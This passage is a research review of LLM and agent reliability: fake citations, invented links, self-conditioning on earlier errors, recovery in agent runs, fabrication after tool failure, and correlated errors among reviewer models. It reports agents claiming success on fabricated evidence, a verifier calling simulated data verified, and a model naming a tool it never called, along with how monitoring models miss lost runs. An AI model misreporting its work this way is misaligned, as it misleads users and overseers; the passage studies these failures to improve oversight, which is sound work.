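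A citation can affect a model's judgement even when the model isn't given the source's text. Khurana and colleagues tested this with about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They presented each claim both without a citation and with an author, publication and year, which were sometimes taken from a real publication and sometimes invented. Seven models, most of them small, responded to all or a sample of the prompts.

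Adding fake citations to false claims lowered the error rate on those claims by up to 14 points for Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. It raised the error rate by up to 5 points for Phi-4 Mini and two Gemma models, and had almost no effect on DeepSeek V3.2. In the first three models, the citations may have prompted closer scrutiny of the claims.

The larger effect was on true claims. Adding a fake citation made all seven models misjudge true claims more often, by 3 to 22 points. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims for six of the seven. The prestige of the publication, whether *Nature* or a minor journal, made no consistent difference.

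Some of these errors may have been objections to the citation. If a prompt credits a well-known fact to a medical paper that doesn't exist, a model that rejects the statement is partly right. The model that graded the answers recorded only whether each one was a hallucination, so the results can't distinguish rejecting the fact from rejecting the citation. The effect was strongest for general knowledge, where even the real citations came from unrelated fields. The experiment shows that a bare citation can affect how a model judges a fact it would otherwise get right. It involved no searching, and an agent that opens the source has more information.

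### Links that never existed

Readers and software can check whether a link opens much more quickly than whether the page supports a claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems produced in answer to 100 research questions. Eight were models with a search function, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations.

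When a link failed to open, Rao and colleagues looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and the link was merely out of date. If it had none, they counted the link as invented. Five of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Links per answer | Invented | Out of date | Invented links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
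| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0.6 |

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But almost three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, so the combined figure mostly reflects that one product. Google's agent invented links at nearly three times the rate of the same model with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent invented them at a lower rate than any of OpenAI's four search models. The extra steps an agent takes do not by themselves make citations better or worse.

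Rao and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each system connects its searches to its writing. A model that writes web addresses from memory after reading many pages can blend parts of real addresses into one that never existed. A scaffold that lets the model cite only pages it has opened prevents this. The out-of-date links support this explanation. OpenAI's agent gave many, which suggests that they came from a real but ageing search index. The four OpenAI search models gave none, so all their dead links appeared to be invented. Rao and colleagues could not confirm this explanation because the companies do not disclose how their systems work.

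The archive method can err in both directions. The archive does not cover the whole web, so the method counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before anyone saved a copy. Some websites show a general page instead of an error message, so an invented address on such a site appears to work. The comparison between systems is more dependable than the exact rates.

The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a second set of questions, from 32 professional and academic fields, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

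### Giving the agent a link checker

Rao and colleagues then turned their method into a tool that an agent can call. The tool tries to open a link and classifies it as live, out of date, probably invented or unclear. Three models answered 435 questions with access to the tool and could replace links that failed. The table shows how many links in their final answers were dead.

| Model | Without the checker | With the checker |
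|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

This is a clear case of an agent correcting its own errors, and it has the features that earlier sections associated with success: the feedback comes from outside the model, arrives before the answer is final, and identifies which link is wrong.

The remaining rates are somewhat too low, because they leave out links the tool couldn't classify. Between 10% and 20% of the links the models proposed led to a paywall, a block on automated visitors or some other unclear response. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. Counting these dead links would add about one or two percentage points to each model's rate, but all three rates would still be well below those without the checker.

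A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, could call the same tool but often failed to use the results. It kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead. Replacing it with GPT-5.1 cut the figure to 0.6%.

A live link also doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim, just as a program that runs without an error may still give the wrong result. An agent can pass this check by replacing a dead link with any page that opens, even an irrelevant one. Rao and colleagues did not measure how well the replacement pages supported the claims.

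### Looking up references

Academic references need a different check, because many have no link. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having them list references in 40 areas of computer science, then looking up each title in academic databases and on the web. The share of references with no match ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

Xu and Qiu's team also compared the models with and without search, and found no benefit on average, with 52.7% of references invalid without search and 54.8% with it. GPT-5's invalid rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0% with search, while the rate for Baidu's ERNIE fell from 75.8% to 68.1%.

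This comparison is a poor test of search, although its result seems to contradict HalluHard, where search removed most reference failures. Xu and Qiu's team switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, so their effects can't be separated. They also controlled both settings through a third-party service, which may not have given the models their developers' search functions. For nine of the 13 models, the rate changed by less than one point, which suggests that search may hardly have affected the answers. HalluHard used the developers' own search functions and is better evidence of what search can do.

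Even without search, agreement between answers can help identify real references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked references from ten models that had no search tool and found that 11% to 57% were fabricated, depending on the model. A reference was real 95.6% of the time when at least three models gave it, and 88.9% of the time when one model gave it at least twice in repeated answers to the same prompt.

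This is majority voting under favourable conditions. There are countless ways to invent a title, so two invented references rarely match, whereas a famous paper comes up repeatedly. When Xu and colleagues repeated their prompts, valid references also recurred far more often than invented ones. But the method favours well-known works, so an agent that kept only the references on which several answers agreed would lose many real but obscure papers.

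It would also do badly with recent work. In Xu and colleagues' data, about 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with almost 99% of those dated 2025. Naser also found that all ten models fabricated more when prompted for recent references rather than foundational ones. A model can't recall a paper published after its training ended, however many attempts it makes, so a search can help most with recent work.

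A model's opinion is a much weaker check than a database lookup. Xu and colleagues had each of the 13 models judge 100 references, half of them valid, with search and reasoning switched on. Average accuracy was only 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. An average this far below chance suggests that the sample or the set-up was unusual, and newer models may do better. ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, but it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references along with all 50 invalid ones. The researchers also inspected 400 references that the software lookup had accepted and 400 that it had rejected, and found that it had been right about all of the first group and 392 of the second.

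### Checking whether the source supports the claim

Looking up a title or opening a link can expose an invented source, but it can't detect the content failures that dominated HalluHard once the models could search. Detecting those requires reading the source. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two graduate students took about ten hours to check some 120 claims from ten answers because they first had to understand the papers.

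The HalluHard judge automates this work. One model splits an answer into claims. For each claim, a model searches until it has enough evidence, up to five times, and the software downloads the most promising pages and PDFs. It then selects about 1,500 words of relevant passages, and a model compares them with the claim. The judge agreed with the two students on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions. An older method that reads only the short previews in search results agreed with the students on 81.8%. The previews can omit the passage that supports a claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that only seems to support it.

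An agent could run a check like this on its own draft. Suppose 30% of its claims lack support, as with Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions, and the check is right 88% of the time for both supported and unsupported claims. It would flag most of the unsupported claims, and only about 6% of the claims that passed would lack support. It would also wrongly flag about one in eight of the supported claims. The agent would then have to search again, weaken the flagged claims or delete them. Deleting them all would make the report more reliable but about a third shorter.

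## How a mistake early in a run survives to the end

Tests, link checkers and source lookups all miss some mistakes. A missed mistake becomes part of the agent's history, which the model reads before every later action. The rest of the run may expose the mistake or build on it.

### Planting wrong answers in a model's history

In the running-total experiment described earlier, the models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, even though the prompts supplied everything they needed. Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations: the growing length of the context, regardless of its content, and self-conditioning.

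To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose how many of these were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counts as correct if the model makes the right change to the previous total, even if that total is wrong. Suppose the history gives a total of 50 when the true total is 40. If the next word is worth 7, then 57 is a correct turn. The loss of accuracy since the first turn splits into two parts:

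A₁ − A₁₀₀(e) = [A₁ − A₁₀₀(0)] + [A₁₀₀(0) − A₁₀₀(e)]

A₁ is the accuracy at turn 1, and A₁₀₀(e) is the accuracy at turn 100 when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong. The first bracket measures the effect of a long error-free history, and the second measures self-conditioning.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they did not cope better with a history full of their own mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose.

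This probably happens because a language model is trained to produce the most probable continuation of a text, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is a probable continuation. The same tendency helps the model imitate worked examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so there is no reason to expect size alone to remove the effect.

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in this test. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the planted history was entirely right or entirely wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task instead of continuing the text, and because the scaffold deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The models' chains of thought did not refer to their earlier answers. Ordinary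 models still did worse after a history with more errors, even when prompted to reason step by step.

Sinha and colleagues also prompted models to verify the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

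Hiding old turns worked better. When the scaffold showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, the model stayed accurate for longer, and shorter windows helped more. This suits a running total because the next step needs only the latest total and the next word, but an agent debugging a program may need to know what it tried forty steps ago. Even for a running total, the window only makes further errors less likely and can't correct a total that is already wrong.

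Agents show similar behaviour on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are only suggestive, because an agent might also repeat a mistake when it can't find a better action.

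### A wrong count that nothing corrects

Self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely, but an early mistake can persist even if the model makes no others. A running total that is 10 too high stays 10 too high if the model adds correctly from then on.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) isolated this effect with a 400-step bookkeeping task. Each message contained a record with a short code and two whole numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, had to reply with the number of records so far, the code and the sum of the two numbers, and to report any code it had seen before. The count was the easiest part, because the model only had to add 1 to its previous count. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never miscounted.

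Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The model lost count in all 20 runs, and 5,072 of its 8,000 counts were wrong. But its errors in processing the current record did not clearly increase (0.6% of steps, compared with 0.8% without the block). A list of the codes already seen, intended to help the model spot duplicates, also made it lose count in every run. Extra context can therefore disrupt a value the model has to carry forward while barely affecting its work on the current step, so a test of single steps would not reveal the problem.

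In a follow-up, Serval changed one count in the model's history, around step 100, to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. In runs with irrelevant text, 15 of 20 contained a counting error without this reminder, and none of 20 did with it.

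These reminders came from a program that already had the correct answer. A scaffold can provide similar reminders about a count, a file path or today's date, but it can't correct an agent's theory of why a program crashes this way. The experiment also used one small model, and it repeated the reminder at every step, so it is unclear whether a single correction would have been enough.

### Ninety-five failed runs

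In real tasks, the inherited error is more often a false belief than a wrong number. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner on the company chat where some code was, then download the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited for Alex to reply. It was still waiting when the run ended 81 turns later.

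For their main study, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several models worked together, mostly on research questions. Claude, an AI model, read each log in full and recorded the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against that mistake, and how the agents responded.

The mistakes occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The most common kind was a wrong decision made with adequate information, which occurred in 42% of runs. In another 26%, the mistake was a fabrication, such as a made-up file path passed to a tool, and in 11%, the agent misread or dropped a result.

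The failure usually became visible much later, after a further 67% of the run at the median. In the meantime, most runs produced evidence that something was wrong:

| What the log showed | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the mistake before the run failed | 68 |
| An agent acted on this evidence | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on | 19 |
| An agent received the evidence and no agent mentioned it | 41 |
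| An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
| An agent retried, replanned or responded in some other way | 34 |
| The response removed the whole mistake | 0 |

72% of the failed runs contained contradicting evidence, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Four of the 34 responses removed part of the mistake.

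### Why a new plan can repeat the failure

The usual response was to retry or make a new plan. Replanning changes the next action, but the model bases the new plan on the same history, which still contains the false belief. Unless the agent identifies and rejects that belief, the new plan is likely to fail for the same reason as the old one. Wang and colleagues found that loops often came back in a slightly different form.

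*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to create a shared folder at a fixed location and set its permissions. Its first command used sudo, which runs other commands with administrator rights, and failed with the error "sudo: not found". This meant only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder.

The agent's next command would run sudo only if it had first created the folder, so the same error appearing again was evidence that the folder now existed. The agent took it as further proof that it was blocked, and its later plans were reasonable given that mistake. It tried a temporary location, then built the folder in its home directory and set the permissions there. Finally, it checked those permissions and found them correct, but the folder was in the wrong place.

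Restoring an earlier state can also leave the original fault in place. Wang and colleagues judge that returning the agent to the point just before its mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have resumed with the same fault.

These findings have several limits. No human annotators checked Claude's records, although 88 of the runs already had human labels for the decisive mistake. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. In some runs, the agents couldn't finish because a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. This happened in 25 of the 58 runs in one part of the source collection.

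Wang and colleagues found no response that removed the mistake, largely because they looked only at failed runs and, in each, recorded a mistake that contributed to the failure. Their count would usually have left out any mistake that an agent fully repaired. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human annotators, the agents had repaired the earlier error and then failed because of another one. A sample of failed runs can show how mistakes survive, but not how often agents recover from them.

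### How often agents recover

Measuring recovery requires successful runs as well as failed ones. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,794 runs, 610 successful and 1,184 failed, on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The runs came from seven 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and people reviewed the runs and decided every label.

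In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12.

In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent made no further progress toward recovery (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The median run ended at step 27. In 39% of failed runs, the decisive error left no step in which to recover, though 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Because the annotators worked in hindsight, "unrecoverable" means only that the agent did not recover, even if it could have.

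In one run, GPT-5 made a mistake at step 2 that it did not discover until step 23. It tried to enter the folder that held a code repository, but the command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared when it tried to save its work to the repository, because it was not inside one.

More than half of the decisive errors (58%) involved information that the agent already had or could easily have checked. In the largest group, 31% of the total, the agent acted on an unverified assumption, as in the website and sudo examples. Missing knowledge accounted for 24%. One more tool call at the right time might therefore have prevented many of these failures.

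Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. When signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This suggests that responding to a signal matters more than receiving one. But part of the gap comes from how Zhao and colleagues measured it. They counted only responses made before recovery became impossible, and in failed runs the first signal often came after that point. Successful runs have no such point, so a response at any time counted. Some errors are also easier to fix than others, and agents may respond more readily to errors they know how to fix.

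The 71% figure is the share of successful runs that contained an error, not the chance that an agent recovers after making one. About 433 of the 610 successful runs contained an error, as did nearly all of the 1,184 failed runs, so a rough estimate of that chance is 27% (433 out of 1,617).

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this chance directly in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and got a similar result. They studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After its first mistake, an agent went on to complete the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake. The two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both took many of their runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer. Rahman and colleagues also left out failures that built up gradually without one identifiable mistake, which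 made up about 43% of all failed runs.

They also measured how errors cluster. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Some parts of a task are harder than others and produce several errors in a row, and an agent acting on one false belief can take several wrong steps. Only an experiment that plants errors, like the one with running totals, can separate these causes.

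Still, a correct step often followed a wrong one. If the chance of an error depended only on the previous step, a streak of errors would last an average of 1/(1 − 0.404), or 1.7 steps, in software engineering and 2.4 steps in computer use. But a streak can end without the agent having repaired anything. For example, an agent can write a good web page in the wrong folder, and an annotator who judges steps one at a time may mark this as correct. The last step looked correct in 84% of the failed runs in these two fields.

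### Failures with and without an error message

Recovery rates differed greatly between types of task. In software engineering, agents solved 72% of the tasks in which they made a first mistake, even though they overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning 76% of the time. In computer use, they usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of such tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. A failing test shows a programming agent that its work is wrong, and a passing test later confirms the repair. An agent at a command line may know that something is wrong but have no way to confirm that it has fixed the problem.

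Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in all four scaffolds they examined, so the scaffold seemed to matter less than the task. But the tasks also differed in difficulty, and different models attempted them. The researchers describe their results on recovery and on differences between fields as directional.

An experiment on a narrower question gives firmer evidence that explicit signals matter. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for information it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The scaffold forced the model to call the tool and always returned an unusable result. Two of the eight kinds of failure came with an error status, and the other six came with the status "ok". The table shows how often the model either stated a value without a warning or declined for a false reason,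 such as a nonexistent privacy rule.

| What the tool returned | Status | Misleading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value hidden as "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |

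The model always passed on a failure that the tool reported, but it gave a misleading answer up to 45% of the time when it had to work out from the content that the call had failed. If it invented a balance during a longer run, that balance would enter the history and look the same as a real one.

Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered. Misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse. They believe this works because it gives the model an explicit alternative to answering. They also examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

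The status line keeps a false value out of the history and gives the scaffold a signal it can detect automatically, but it doesn't recover the missing value. Most of the results come from one 2025 model, and a larger model from the same family graded the answers. Every repeated call returned the same unusable result, so the experiment measured honest reporting, not the ability to find the answer another way.

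### Tools skipped and results ignored

Even a tool that works perfectly is no help if the agent doesn't call it or disregards what it returns. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured these failures separately with 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool. The tool returned a value chosen to differ from the one the model would probably remember, such as an unexpected share price, so the answer revealed which of the two the model had used. The other 250 questions needed no tool. Four of the 19 models show the range on the 750 questions that required one:

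| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. This seriously weakens the argument that agents are more reliable because they can get new evidence. An agent that skips a lookup answers from memory, as in a single pass, and adds nothing to its history that could contradict the answer.

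Calling tools more often doesn't solve the problem by itself. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on 98% of the questions that didn't need one. On the questions that did, it ignored about 38% of the results it received. Another small model, GLM-4-9B, made no valid tool calls at all. In several cases, it still gave plausible values and named a tool as its source, so a reader who saw only the final answer would have thought the tool had run.

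Models ignored tool results more often in some subjects than in others. Among the models that rarely made unnecessary calls, the median rate by an automatic count was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that a familiar figure, such as a well-known company's share price, may compete with the figure from the tool. The questions were designed to mislead, so these percentages overstate how often models ignore ordinary results. Because each question allowed only one round of tool use, *ToolFailBench* also can't show whether an agent would have noticed the problem later.

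Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, looked at how such failures unfold over several steps. Roig read 900 runs by three models without reasoning, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, on tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. Four kinds of failure kept recurring:

- The agent acted without looking, for example by guessing the names of a database's columns instead of inspecting them.
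- When something in the task didn't exist, the agent substituted a plausible alternative.
- Irrelevant material, such as extra tables in a database, led the agent to a wrong conclusion.
- On longer tasks, the agent wrote badly formed tool calls or got stuck repeating itself.

A wrong guess does little harm if the tool rejects it. One task was to create files in a folder that did not yet exist. An agent that assumed the folder existed would get an error message and could then create the folder. Substituting a plausible name is more dangerous because the query may run normally and return a real answer to a different question.

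Model size did not explain which models avoided these failures. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter Granite on some of the tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 did much better than either and also scored higher than the original DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture. Roig attributes the difference to additional reinforcement learning. This fits the running-total experiment, where models trained to reason resisted their earlier errors and larger models without that training did not.

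### Stopping a failed run or repairing it

Agents that fail to recover usually keep working. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, only 18% of failures ended soon after recovery became impossible. In 24% of failures, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, which took up 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. In 26%, the agent at some stage claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and it nearly always started doing so when recovery became impossible or later. An agent's report of success is therefore least trustworthy when the agent has been struggling.

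One remedy, which Zhao and colleagues suggest, is to stop a repair once it has taken longer than successful repairs usually do. The limit would have to be generous. Half of the successful repairs took five steps or more, so a cut-off at five would end many runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

Another remedy is to have a second model watch the run and interrupt it after a mistake. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and had it predict whether each was already beyond recovery. Its predictions that a run was lost were right 82% of the time, but it identified only 18% of the lost runs, or 29% when it also had the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten of the lost runs before they were beyond recovery, so it could seldom have prevented a failure.

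Finding the exact mistake is also difficult, even in a complete log. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, and the best found the first mistake in 27% of failed software engineering runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. When an answer within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best reached about half. An agent that goes back to the wrong step to repair a run may keep the original error or throw away good work.

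The models also had trouble telling good runs from bad ones. On software engineering runs, GPT-5.5 detected 82% of the failures, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the runs without a mistake. An agent that started a repair after every GPT-5.5 flag would therefore interrupt more than half of its good runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the runs without a mistake, but it missed two-thirds of the failures.

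Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, on runs in which people had checked the label of every step. Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models. They used it to choose the most promising of several complete attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where this method solved 78.0% of tasks and the best single agent in the comparison solved 76.8%.

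Scout avoided inherited mistakes by choosing an attempt with a different history, much as voting over several answers does in single-pass generation. It did not help any agent recover during a run. Rahman and colleagues propose using it to interrupt an agent as soon as it makes a mistake, but have not tested this.

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent model reading the neglected evidence could have caught the mistake in 74% of the 95 runs they studied. Checking beliefs against the environment before acting could have caught it in 43%, and refusing to store any claim without a source in 38%. These judgements are based on the logs, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. Serval's reminders and the status line from Sethi and colleagues have better experimental support, but they deal with simpler errors. The reminders correct a number the scaffold already has, and the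 status line stops the agent from turning a failed lookup into a false claim.

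## Several agents checking one another

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent model could have caught the mistake in about three-quarters of the failed runs they read. Many developers build teams of agents hoping that a second agent will catch what the first one missed. The second agent helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. A reviewer that would have made the same mistake will approve the work, and the user will then trust a wrong answer more.

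Suppose two agents answer the same yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the questions. If their errors coincide, both are wrong on nearly 10%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

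Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are independent. When both error rates are 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Both agents wrong | First agent's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to what researchers have measured, the agents agree on about 89% of the questions, and about 5% of those shared answers are wrong. Agreement therefore only halves the error rate. On the other 11%, one agent is right and the other is wrong, and someone still has to find out which one is right.

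A more accurate reviewer offers a firmer guarantee than one that is only different, because the two agents can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. If the first agent errs 10% of the time and the reviewer errs 5% of the time, at least half of the first agent's errors will cause a disagreement.

### How often models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or built on the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models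 improve, an agent checking another's work has fewer mistakes to find, but it may be more likely to share the ones that remain.

Kim and Garg's team also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake. A weak reviewer can therefore approve another agent's errors and reject its correct answers.

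Models' errors can overlap more in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Models sometimes appear to share an error because the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same answer and been marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such cases were rare, and the key was right for most of the questions that all 37 models missed.

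Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it rests on only 17 problems. A system that can only choose among its members' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to one model, can't solve a problem that every member gets wrong.

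### Nine reviewers, about two votes

If errors were independent, a large panel of reviewers would be far more accurate than any of its members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer.

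Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a measured correlation of 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

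The panel of nine judges scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a test where models choose the better of two responses.

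Requiring more votes to reject a piece of work reduces false alarms but lets more bad work through. Suppose two reviewers each pass 10% of bad work and reject 10% of good work, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 in both cases. If either reviewer can reject the work, 4.6% of bad work passes and 15.4% of good work is rejected. If both must object, the two figures swap. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose such thresholds. The best rule depended on the reviewers' error rates for good and bad work, and on how harmful each kind of mistake was. For example, one objection might be enough to stop the process for a team reviewing payments but not for a team sorting news articles.

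### Choosing reviewers that differ

Choosing a reviewer from another developer may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models with downloadable weights, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But both models in a mixed pair still accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

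The formula for two agents explains why the benefit is so small. A drop of 0.1 in the correlation changed the rate of shared errors by about one percentage point, while the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer who picks a reviewer for its brand may gain less than one who picks the most accurate model available.

Selecting the models more carefully helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a file-compression program compressed their responses together. They used this to select varied groups of five models, which they compared with other groups of similar accuracy. Under majority voting, the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others, which is a useful reduction, but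 only of about a tenth.

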